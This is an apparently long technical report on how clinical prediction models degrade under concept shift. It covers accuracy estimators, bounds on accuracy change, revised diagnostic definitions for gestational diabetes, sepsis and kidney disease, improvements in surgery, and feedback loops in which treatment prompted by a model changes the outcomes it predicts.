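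Under **label shift**, an analyst can estimate accuracy by reweighting old cases by class. At launch, 60% of patients with the event and 10% of patients without it were in the high group, and label shift means these percentages stay the same. Suppose the high group grows to 30% of patients. If p is the new share of patients with the event, then 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3, so p = 0.4. The event has become twice as common, so the analyst doubles the weight of old cases that had it. Since the model is right for 60% of patients with the event and 90% of those without it, accuracy is now 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%.

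The same weights can be used to measure calibration. They give a true event rate that is now 80% in the high group and 23% in the low group, although the model still gives scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general estimator in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*. The estimator requires every class in the new data to have appeared in the old data. In their image-recognition tests, its estimates were more accurate with the true class weights than with estimated ones, so errors in the weights cause part of its inaccuracy.

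The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence. The two are equal if the model is **calibrated in the new period**, meaning that its confidence still matches how often it is right. But assuming calibration means assuming much of what the analyst wants to find out, because a model calibrated on old data stays calibrated only if the relationship between its scores and outcomes stays the same.

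The wrong estimator gives a wrong answer without warning. When the high group grows to 30% through label shift, importance weighting gives an accuracy of 81% instead of the correct 78%. When the high group shrinks to 10% through covariate shift, the label-shift method estimates the event rate as zero and gives an accuracy of 90% instead of 87%.

Under concept shift with stable inputs, all three methods give the same wrong estimate. Every importance weight equals 1, because no input has become more or less common. The label-shift equation returns the old event rate, so the class weights are also 1. Average confidence does not change. For the sepsis model, each method estimates an accuracy of 94.2% in both cases, but the true accuracy is 91.2% in Case A and 88.2% in Case B.

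An assumption can also specify the form of a change but not its size. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which the features keep their distribution but random errors corrupt the labels, regardless of the input. If such errors flipped 5% of the sepsis outcomes, the model's measured accuracy would be 89.8%. The analyst would still need some recent labels to learn the error rate, which is the only unknown.

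### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed an estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated. It works in three steps.

1. Give every case in an old labelled validation set a score for how sure the model is, such as its top probability or its negative entropy.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of validation cases scoring below t equals the model's error rate on those cases.
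3. Apply the same threshold to the new, unlabelled cases. The share scoring below t is the estimated error rate, and the rest is the estimated accuracy.

ATC's estimate is accurate as long as the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, so ATC does not have to identify which answers are wrong. Step 2 guarantees that the two numbers are equal for the old data, but this is only an assumption for the new data.

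The assumption held up well in many of the tests. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. ATC did much worse when the new images contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories. In the hardest of these tests, which used categories of non-living objects, it was off by 18 points, though average confidence was off by 30.

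With stable inputs, ATC can only return the old accuracy. The model and the threshold are fixed, so the share of cases below the threshold depends only on P(X). If P(X) has not changed, that share still equals the old error rate. In the sepsis example, suppose confidence varies slightly among the flagged patients, so that a threshold can separate them. The model made 580 errors at launch, so ATC sets its threshold just above the 580 least confident cases. In Case B the model makes 1,180 errors, but 580 cases still fall below the threshold, so ATC still estimates accuracy at 94.2%.

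Two rival estimators in the same tests also give unchanged estimates when inputs are stable. One adds the change in average confidence to the old accuracy, and that change is zero. The other trains two models that differ only in their random starting conditions and uses their rate of disagreement as the error estimate, and that rate stays the same. If a hospital's dashboard shows 94.2% for twelve months in a row, it may therefore be repeating one old measurement.

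### How far accuracy could have moved

Data that cannot determine a single value may still limit the range. The table shows the possible values for the sepsis model when its inputs are stable, ignoring chance variation in the rates.

| What is known besides the inputs | Possible accuracy | Possible PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 780 patients had the outcome | 82.2% to 97.8% | 0% to 78% |
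| No patient type's risk moved by more than 5 points | 89.2% to 96.5% | 55% to 65% |
| Both of these facts | 93.2% to 95.2% | 55% to 65% |
| P(Y\|X) is unchanged | 94.2% | 60% |

If nothing restricts how P(Y|X) can change, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 100%, if every flagged patient and no one else develops sepsis, to 0%, if the reverse happens. The old labels do not narrow this range, because nothing links the old P(Y|X) to the new one.

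Knowing the total number of outcomes narrows the range of possible accuracy considerably. If k of the 780 outcomes occur among flagged patients, the model is right about those k patients and about all but 780 − k of the 9,000 unflagged patients. That makes k + 9,000 − (780 − k) = 8,220 + 2k correct decisions. Since k can be anything from 0 to 780, accuracy lies between 82.2% and 97.8%. A hospital often has this total long before outcomes are matched to individual predictions. The total constrains PPV much less, because every flag could still be a false alarm.

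A limit on how far P(Y|X) can move also bounds the change in accuracy. If the chance of the outcome changes by at most δ for every input, then with two classes, the chance that the model's decision is right also changes by at most δ. Accuracy is the average of those chances, so it also changes by at most δ. In the table, accuracy can fall by 5 points but rise by only 2.3, because the risk among unflagged patients starts at 2% and cannot fall below zero.

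A sharper version uses the average change instead of the largest. In Case B, risk changes by 30 points for a tenth of patients and by 3.33 points for the rest, an average of 6 points, and accuracy falls by exactly 6 points. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a related bound on the error of a classifier trained on old data, which includes the same average plus the distance between the old and new input distributions. When the inputs are stable, that distance is zero, so of these two terms only the average change in P(Y|X) remains.

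The best-known bound in domain adaptation, which Ben-David sets out in the same 2012 overview, has a similar structure. The new error is at most the old error, plus a measure of how much the inputs differ, plus a term λ. To find λ, take each allowed rule, add its errors in the two periods, and choose the lowest sum. In Case B, if the allowed rules include flagging nobody, that is the best single rule. It misses 7.8% of patients in each period, so λ is 15.6%. The old error is 5.8%, so the bound allows a new error of up to 21.4%, which is loose compared with the true figure of 11.8%. Calculating λ also requires outcomes from the new period.

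### Whether the worst cases matter in practice

One objection to these proofs is that they rely on contrived situations. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) start from this complaint in *Beyond Discrepancy*, pointing out that many models perform well on data quite unlike their training data, though theory rarely guarantees that they will. ATC's small errors on many benchmarks also support the objection, and some of those benchmarks may even include mild concept shift. On product reviews, for instance, new reviewers may award stars differently from earlier ones, yet ATC's estimates were off by only 1.6 points.

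Worst-case proofs are poor forecasts because they do not show how often P(Y|X) changes. A model that has worked for years probably will not fail next month. But an estimator's past success supports it only for shifts like those it has already handled. Most of the image benchmarks keep the meaning of the labels fixed, so they offer little evidence about how an estimator would perform after a diagnosis is redefined or a new treatment is introduced.

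Results can also differ sharply between shifts that seem alike. Han and colleagues used old labelled data to set thresholds for recognising human actions, aiming to include the true label 90% of the time in every class. The worst class still reached 87.5% when the camera angle changed, but fell to 0.1% on a dataset recorded with a different sensor. They report that nothing in the old thresholds indicated which result to expect.

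Unlabelled data can occasionally refute an assumption. In the two-group model, label shift can produce a high group of any size between 10% and 60% of patients, so a high group of 5% would rule out label shift. But unlabelled data cannot confirm that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues take a more constructive approach, asking what kind of data a given problem requires. In their example, a learner must choose between two features, only one of which remains reliable in the new setting. Sometimes the learner can identify the unreliable feature from the old labelled data. Sometimes both features work on the old data, but unlabelled new cases show that one no longer matches what the model learned. In other cases, both features fit all the old data and all the new inputs equally well, so the learner needs new labels to choose between them, though a few may be enough.

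Estimating accuracy under concept shift with stable inputs always requires new labels or outside knowledge, because the distribution of inputs is the same whichever P(Y|X) is true. A hospital could justify a limit on the change in risk, such as δ = 5 points, by checking how far risks moved in earlier years among patients with similar records. That evidence would come from recorded outcomes, and it would be weakest just after a change with no precedent in those records.

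## Revised definitions and diagnostic criteria in medicine

Many medical models predict labels that someone assigns by applying a rule to test results. When a committee, a laboratory or a coding authority changes the rule, the same patient can get a different label. Revised rules are one of the clearest causes of concept shift with stable inputs, because the patients don't have to change.

Australian guidelines have twice changed the diagnostic thresholds for gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that develops during pregnancy, since 2007. A laboratory measures a woman's blood glucose after a fast, and again one and two hours after she drinks a sugar solution. She has the condition if any one reading reaches its threshold. The table applies each set of thresholds to a hypothetical woman whose readings are 5.2, 9.0 and 7.5 millimoles per litre.

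| Australian rule | Fasting | One hour | Two hours | Her diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use in 2007 | 5.5 | Not used | 8.0 | None |
| Recommended from 2014 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 8.5 | Gestational diabetes |
| Recommended from 2025 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 9.0 | None |

In general terms, let M be the measurements behind a label, and let g(M) equal 1 when they satisfy the rule and 0 when they do not. Then

P(Y=1|X) = Σ g(m) · P(m|X)

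where the sum runs over all possible measurements m. A new threshold changes g. It does not change P(X), or P(m|X), the chance of each set of readings for a given type of patient. Even a monitor that tracked glucose readings alongside the model's inputs would find nothing unusual, because the change is in the text of a guideline.

Laboratories, hospitals and insurers, as well as committees, can make such changes. A laboratory may keep the threshold but change the formula used to calculate the measurement, and a hospital or insurer may change only the code under which it records the result. These cases differ in whether the model's inputs also change and in how easily an analyst can correct the labels.

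### A diabetes model under new thresholds

The Monash model estimates, early in pregnancy, a woman's risk of later being diagnosed with gestational diabetes. Its inputs are age, body mass index, ethnicity, family history of diabetes, previous gestational diabetes and previous obstetric complications. Its developers fitted it to 2,880 pregnancies in Melbourne in 2007, when 8.9% of the women had the condition. In *External validation and updating of a prediction model for the diagnosis*, Cooray, De Silva and colleagues (2021) applied it to 26,474 pregnancies from 2016 to 2018, when the 2014 diagnostic criteria were in force and 18% of the women had the condition.

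The model predicted about 2,300 cases, 48.5% of the 4,756 that doctors diagnosed. This implies an average predicted risk of 8.7%, almost exactly the 2007 rate. Someone monitoring the average score would have seen little reason for concern while the rate of diagnosis doubled.

The model still ranked women reasonably well. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the AUROC or c-statistic). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Monash model's AUC on the newer pregnancies was 0.698. Cooray and colleagues corrected its scores with a new baseline and a single scaling factor, which brought the predicted total into line with the actual one. The AUC stayed at 0.698 because rescaling does not change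 the order of the patients. Refitting the weight of every input, with new ethnicity categories, raised the AUC to 0.732.

The new thresholds may not explain all of the missing cases. In 2007, only women with a high result on a preliminary glucose test took the full test, whereas the later policy was to give every woman the full test. The later data also came from three hospitals instead of one.

Benhalima, Hanssens and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Pregnancy Outcomes Using the New IADPSG Recommendation*, isolated the effect of changing a definition by applying two sets of criteria to the same 6,727 pregnancies. Under the older Carpenter and Coustan criteria, 222 women had gestational diabetes, compared with 382 under the international criteria that Australia adopted in 2014. A model perfectly calibrated to the older criteria would therefore have predicted only 58% of the new total. The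 newly labelled women were younger on average than the original cases (31.6 years against 33.3), so the chance of a diagnosis rose by a larger factor for younger women, and multiplying every score by the same number would not correct for that.

A new definition can also change a model's inputs after a delay. A woman diagnosed with gestational diabetes in one pregnancy has a history of it in the next, and the Monash model uses that history. About 7% of women had such a history in the 2016–2018 data, compared with 1.9% in 2007. The wider definition probably contributed to the rise, although the hospitals and the handling of missing records also differed. An input monitor might detect the change, but only after enough women had returned for another pregnancy.

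Australia has since raised the thresholds. CESPHN's *ADIPS GDM Diagnostic Criteria changes 2025* (2025), a notice from a Sydney health network, cites concerns about over-diagnosis and uneven benefits for lower-risk women. ADIPS (2024), the society that writes the guidelines, acknowledges that clinics may need a plan for women with mildly raised glucose who no longer qualify for the diagnosis. The refitted Monash model was trained on labels based on the 2014 thresholds, so it will probably overestimate risk wherever doctors adopt the new ones.

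### One sepsis model, three definitions

The older definition of sepsis required an infection and signs of inflammation throughout the body, which doctors judged from temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Sepsis-3, published in 2016, requires a suspected or proven infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades how badly six organ systems are failing. According to *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques*, the older rule identifies most cases, but it also includes people whose inflammation has other causes and misses some patients whose organs are failing without the usual signs.

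Sepsis-3 did not fully replace the older approach. US hospitals still report the quality of their sepsis care under SEP-1, which combines the inflammation criteria with organ dysfunction. Public health agencies use another definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, which is based on sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared all three definitions on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024. They used a model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, which their hospitals had trained on Sepsis-3 labels. The patients and scores were the same under each definition, so only the labels differed.

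| Definition | Cases | AUC | Reported PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The three PPVs are hard to compare because they appear to come from different cut-offs, but a rough calculation can hold the cut-off fixed. At the cut-off behind the Sepsis-3 figure, the model flags 21.2% of visits, or about 42,000. Only 2,366 cases meet the SEP-1 definition, so even if the model flagged every one of them, its PPV would be at most about 5.6%. If a hospital switched its labels from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, the PPV of the same flags would therefore fall by at least half, while the AUC would rise from 0.89 to 0.94.

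Labels can also change without a new definition, because analysts can turn the same published text into different database queries. Sepsis-3, for example, does not specify exactly when sepsis begins, so analysts can date it from when organ function worsens, when doctors first suspect infection, or the earlier of the two. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three types of model under each reading. The choice of reading changed the AUC by up to 6 percentage points, slightly more than the choice of model did.

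Part of that difference came from the patients included rather than the labels. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so each reading excluded different patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three readings, a neural network's best AUC under one reading fell from 0.856 to 0.805, close to its results of 0.796 and 0.793 under the other two. A new label definition can therefore change the distribution of inputs by changing which cases enter an evaluation.

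### Kidney function and the change of formula

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually estimate this rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and call the result the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). An eGFR below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Many laboratories used a formula called MDRD before moving to a newer one, CKD-EPI.

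Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) scanned 1,010 prediction tasks in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* and found that this move had disrupted several models. The models used US insurance records to predict whether a patient would have a given outcome in the next three months. The records listed eGFR results under six codes, which differed by formula and by whether the laboratory had adjusted the result for race. Ji and colleagues at first treated a result below 60 under each code as a separate outcome.

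In their data, the switch took place between 2017 and 2018. To test its effect, they trained one model on each year and compared the two on data from 2018. For four of the six outcomes, the 2018 model was significantly better. The older models failed in two ways:

- A 2017 model for low MDRD results might correctly foresee that a patient's eGFR would be low. But if the laboratory now recorded the result under CKD-EPI, the prediction counted as a false alarm.
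- A 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results had learned from the limited number of cases at laboratories that switched early. In 2018 it missed many of the low results that now appeared under that code.

The effect can be large. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain medical history have a low eGFR, and the share of these patients whose laboratory uses MDRD falls from 90% to 10% as laboratories switch to CKD-EPI. Among all patients with that history, the chance of a low MDRD result drops from 27% to 3%, and the chance of a low CKD-EPI result rises from 3% to 27%. Their overall chance of a low result stays at 30%, if we ignore small differences between the formulas.

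Ji and colleagues fixed the problem by pooling the six codes into one outcome, a low eGFR under any of them. Its frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. The 2017 and 2018 models for this outcome both reached an AUC of about 0.91 on the 2018 data, so the older model identified patients with poor kidney function about as well as the newer one.

They class this case as label shift because the frequency of each recorded outcome changed, but concept shift better describes the separate outcomes. Strict label shift would have left the inputs within each outcome class unchanged. In 2018, however, the patients without a low MDRD result included many with poor kidney function whose laboratory had changed formula. Strict label shift also multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged, so a new model should rank patients no better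 than a well-trained old one. The AUC results are therefore evidence against strict label shift, although the 2017 CKD-EPI model may also have been poorly trained because there were few early CKD-EPI cases.

The inputs probably changed as well. The models used more than 15,000 features, including laboratory measurements from the previous 30 days. A monitor that counted codes might have detected CKD-EPI results replacing MDRD results. That signal would have been absent if the models had used only age, diagnoses and raw creatinine.

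### The 2021 kidney equation

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation adjusted for race, and a 2021 version removed the adjustment. The threshold of 60 stayed the same. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* calculated that the new equation would move more than 5 million US adults to a different disease stage. The share with an eGFR below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black adults and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among others. A model calibrated to the old equation in both groups would underestimate risk for Black adults and overestimate it for others, and the errors would partly cancel in the total.

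Within a single study, many labels can change while the total changes little. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* applied both versions to 8,886 people at high risk of heart disease, and counted some of them as having kidney disease because of protein in their urine. The number with kidney disease fell by only 147, from 3,362 to 3,215, but 308 people lost the label and 161 gained it, so 469 labels changed.

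The effect of a new equation depends on how many patients lie near the threshold. In the patients studied in *When equations disagree*, up to 29% no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the 2021 version. In contrast, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the new version barely changed who met the criteria among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Their estimated risks of heart disease were also virtually identical under both versions. A hospital therefore can't rely on a national or foreign figure to judge how badly its own model is affected.

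Many clinical models take eGFR as an input, so the 2021 equation changes their inputs as well as their labels, and a monitor may raise an alarm. For a model that takes creatinine, age and sex instead, the equation changes only the label.

### A new coding system

In October 2015, US health care moved from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth, which had five times as many diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) reports that 27% of the old codes have convoluted mappings to the new ones and 3% have no counterpart.

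A model trained on insurance records up to the end of 2013 predicted heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease. Its AUC declined gradually at first, then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015, even though the old diagnosis codes had been translated using the official mapping. The recorded frequency of some diagnoses, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, roughly doubled or more after the switch to the new codes.

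The models here used diagnosis codes as inputs and also predicted diagnoses, so this was not a concept shift with stable inputs, and an input monitor could have detected many changes. Lee and colleagues tried to repair their models by reweighting earlier patients to match the new mix of codes. In one case, accuracy at predicting heart failure 90 days ahead rose only from 62.5% to 63.4%.

### Whether the model has got worse

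After a revision, a model's measured performance may fall even though it predicts the old outcome as well as ever. An analyst can check for this by scoring the same predictions against labels from both the old and new definitions. If performance falls only under the new definition, the revision is the likely cause. If it falls under both, something else has changed too, such as the patients or their treatment.

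A model that still predicts the old outcome well may be unfit for use. If a clinic uses the Monash model to estimate how many women will need diabetes care, it needs predictions of the diagnosis doctors now make, and a forecast of half the true number is a serious error. If it mainly wants to identify the women at highest risk, the model's ranking may still be good enough.

When the aim is to prevent harm, both the old and new labels may be the wrong target. Benhalima and colleagues found that 30.5% of the newly labelled women had a caesarean section, compared with 32.4% of women who qualified under the old rule and 23.3% of those with normal glucose. This gives some support to the wider definition, although a diagnosis can itself influence how doctors manage a birth. In the study of people at high risk of heart disease, those who gained the kidney disease label under the 2021 equation showed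 no increase in adverse outcomes compared with people who did not have the label under either version. Only 161 people gained it, so the estimate is very uncertain.

### Relabelling past cases

If the old records contain the measurements behind the label, an analyst can apply the new rule to those measurements. In the formula for P(Y=1|X), this replaces the old g with the new one and leaves P(m|X) unchanged. Before any new outcomes arrive, the analyst can then calculate the model's accuracy, PPV and calibration under the new rule, and recalibrate or retrain the model. The text of the new rule provides the outside knowledge needed for these estimates, provided that patients with the same inputs still have the same measurements as before.

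Some revisions are easy to apply to old records. The 2021 kidney equation needs only creatinine, age and sex, which laboratories often keep. Women who had the full glucose test under Australia's 2014 rule should have all three readings on file, so a clinic can check which of them meet the 2025 thresholds.

The Melbourne records from 2007 are less useful because women who passed the preliminary test did not take the full one, so nobody knows how many would have qualified under the 2014 rule. Relabelling only the women with full results would leave out some of the women a wider definition might add.

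Sepsis-3 requires the times of blood cultures and antibiotics as well as laboratory results. Cohen and colleagues excluded every patient from their database's older record system because hospital staff recorded antibiotics infrequently before 2004. An analyst working with ICD codes has to rely on an imperfect mapping unless the underlying clinical notes are available.

Pooling codes, as Ji and colleagues did, is a simpler alternative when two codes mean nearly the same thing. It does not recalculate any values, so a patient with an eGFR of 58 under one formula and 62 under the other would still change label. The matching AUCs suggest that this did little harm to the ranking of patients in their data, but calibration could still have been affected.

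### Keeping a dated register

Hospitals can often learn of a revised definition before it affects any labels. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. When a guideline has a start date, a hospital can know the model's expiry date in advance, which is rarely possible otherwise.

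Staff could keep a dated register of definition changes. For each model, they would list the rule that defines its outcome label, the formulas and codes that the rule depends on, and any inputs that use the same formulas or codes. When one of these changes, they would record the old and new versions and the date, check whether past records can be relabelled, and review the model. The register would provide a warning without any statistics, even when the inputs are stable.

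A new definition or formula can come into use years after it is published, so the publication date alone is not enough for the register. The CKD-EPI formula appeared in 2009, but the switch in the insurance data came between 2017 and 2018. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a US task force recommended that all laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately, but a hospital still needs to know when its own laboratory did so. Adoption can also be gradual. Tuscany's regional government changed its rule for gestational diabetes in October 2012, and *Temporal Trends and Determinants of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus and Perinatal Outcomes* treats 2013 as a transition year, with full adoption only from 2014. During such a transition, two patients with identical results may get different labels depending on where they go, so the register should give a start and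 end date for each site.

A register of revisions cannot show how much each one matters. The 2021 kidney equation would belong in a register in Amsterdam as well as in the United States, though it changed almost nothing in Amsterdam. Relabelling a sample of past cases under the new definition can usually show how much a revision matters locally.

Registers also miss unannounced changes. In *Validation is not enough*, a study of four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation, Kopanitsa (2026) notes that changes in clinical workflows and system configuration are common and often undocumented. A new template for clinical notes or a different habit among coding staff can alter what a diagnosis means without a committee's involvement.

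## New treatments, changed policies and new fraud tactics

A label can keep exactly the same meaning while the chance of it changes. Death in hospital was the same event in 2002 as in 2016, but an 80-year-old having a heart valve operation was much less likely to die in 2016. New treatments, changes in what insurers pay for and new criminal tactics can all alter P(Y|X) in this way. The earlier formula for a hidden variable U, something the model does not receive, shows how:

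P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) · P(u|X)

Here U may be the treatment a patient later receives, a patient's insurance plan, or whether a bank customer is being deceived. Either the risk at a given value of U changes, or that value becomes more common among cases with the same inputs.

### Safer heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, using facts known before the operation, such as age and other illnesses. Its developers built it from data on 19,030 patients treated in late 1995 (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*). Surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare have improved since then.

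Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that compared EuroSCORE's predictions with actual deaths across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* (Jones, Loubani and colleagues, 2021) gives yearly figures for narrower groups, including people aged 80 or over who had only a valve operation.

| Patients | Period | Average predicted mortality | Actual mortality |
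|---|---|---|---|
| All heart surgery in the study | 2001 to 2011 | 5.6%, rising to 7.6% | 4.1%, falling to 2.8% |
| Valve surgery, aged 80 or over | 2002/03 to 2015/16 | 14.8%, then 13.8% | 6.9%, falling to 3.1% |

Across all operations, the inputs changed: patients became older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Someone monitoring the scores would have seen predicted mortality rise by about a third, but actual mortality fell by about a third. EuroSCORE already overestimated mortality in 2001. If it had kept overestimating by the same proportion, an average prediction of 7.6% would have corresponded to a mortality of about 5.6%, twice the observed figure. By this rough calculation, the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics halved in ten years. The AUC, which measures only ranking, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

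The valve operations are a closer example of concept shift with stable inputs. The average score for patients aged 80 or over showed no significant trend, but mortality fell by more than half. In the last year, EuroSCORE predicted about 175 deaths among 1,265 patients, and about 39 died.

A steady average score does not prove that P(X) stayed the same, and better surgery may not explain the whole fall in deaths. During this period, doctors began to treat some patients by threading a new valve through a blood vessel instead of operating. Jones and colleagues excluded those procedures and suggest that newer options may have helped keep the average score steady. They also think patients may have become fitter for their age. If the score's inputs do not capture that improvement, it changes P(u|X), whereas a better operation lowers P(Y|X,u). EuroSCORE would overestimate risk in either case.

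The error matters because hospitals and regulators use such scores as benchmarks. In 2011, a hospital with a typical mix of patients and 5.6% mortality would have had twice the average rate, but would still have looked better than EuroSCORE's prediction of 7.6%. To avoid this, the UK bodies that audit heart surgery have repeatedly recalibrated the score.

Multiplying every score by the same number would not fully correct the fixed model. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weight of each risk factor change over time. The weight of urgent surgery stayed fairly stable, but poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than the fixed model assigned them. The scores of patients with those risk factors therefore needed a larger correction than other patients'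 scores.

A new version, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012. According to *Rethinking Preoperative Risk Evaluation*, EuroSCORE II's developers were responding to concerns that the original predicted too many deaths as surgery improved. Dong and colleagues studied UK operations from 2012 to 2019 and found that the performance of EuroSCORE II and several machine-learning models declined, although the inputs also changed.

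Surgical scores can also underestimate risk. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* examined 1,486 operations at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II predicted 3.1% mortality, but 7.9% of patients died. The score underestimated mortality in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no significant trend, so this is a difference between places rather than a change over time. If the hospital had assumed that its score overestimated risk, as outdated scores usually do, and lowered the predictions, it would have made the error worse.

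Even when outcomes are known, an analyst may not know whether a gap between predicted and actual events is a good or bad sign. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a model of hospital readmission at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of their data, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the model's predictions. They point out that this could mean better care or worse calibration, depending on what the hospital uses the model for. It could also be both, since better care can make an old model miscalibrated.

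### When a warning prevents the outcome

Sometimes the model causes the change in treatment. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that its alerts made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so. If the antibiotics work, some patients whom TREWS correctly flagged never go into shock, and their alerts look like false alarms in the records.

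The effect can be large. In the earlier sepsis example, the risk among 1,000 flagged patients fell from 60% to 30% when the share receiving treatment rose from 20% to 80%. If doctors treated more of them because they had come to trust the flags, the model helped prevent 300 cases, and its PPV halved as a result. It still picks out the same patients, who would be in as much danger as ever without treatment.

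Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They note that the models tied to the most effective treatments may look the least accurate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the effect with a published health-record model. The simulation relabelled some flagged but untreated patients as treated and removed some of their bad outcomes. The measured AUC fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model had not changed. The fall follows from the design, because the simulation removed outcomes only from flagged patients. In a real hospital, the size of the drop would depend on how often clinicians act on the flags and how well the treatment works.

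The effect should be weaker, but may not disappear, for a model that diagnoses something already present, because treatment cannot prevent a heart attack that has already happened. In *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe a planned study of T-MACS, a tool used in Greater Manchester to assess people with chest pain. They expect its use to change the relationship between its inputs and its outcome, which includes heart attacks up to 30 days later.

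#### Retraining on altered outcomes

A hospital that sees PPV fall from 60% to 30% may retrain the model on recent data. The new model gives patients like these a score of 0.3, because 30% of them developed sepsis when their doctors were warned. If the cut-off is 0.5, the model no longer flags them, so doctors go back to treating 20% of the group and the sepsis rate returns to 60%.

A better treatment can reverse the ranking of patients by risk. If every flagged patient received a treatment that cut their risk to 1%, while unflagged patients had a 2% risk, a retrained model would rate the patients most at risk without treatment as safer than everyone else. Davis and colleagues describe this danger as "updating away useful signals".

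Clinicians reduce the effect in practice because they do not rely on the score alone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that they also use information the model lacks. A doctor who can see that a patient is deteriorating will usually act without a flag from the model.

The best estimate of the damage comes from a simulation in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023). The simulation used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston and varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. It fixed sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag. After one round of retraining, a model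 that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, so it raised many more false alarms while catching the same share of deaths.

Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. When Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a kidney injury model and then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A team building its first model could therefore train it on outcomes that another model had altered, without knowing it. The range is wide because the loss depends on assumptions about treatment and adherence, and hospitals rarely know either in advance.

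#### Predictions that make themselves true

A model's errors can also become harder to see when its predictions lead clinicians to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the predicted survival for this group drops to 0%.

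Outcome labels do not reveal this problem. The model predicted that these patients would die, and they did, so its accuracy and calibration look excellent. If ECMO improves enough to save many such patients, the hospital's records will contain no cases that show it.

#### Separating the model's effect from other changes

Feng and colleagues considered monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the model has not altered their outcomes. In the sepsis example, 70% of untreated flagged patients develop sepsis both before and after doctors start to act on the flags, which correctly shows that the underlying risk has not changed. Overall measures such as the AUC mislead when calculated only on untreated patients, because these patients mostly have low scores and their mix of scores changes as doctors come to trust the model. Comparing patients with the same score avoids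 this problem.

Feng and colleagues prove that the comparison is valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how the patients would have fared without treatment.
- Doctors' decisions are related to that risk, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

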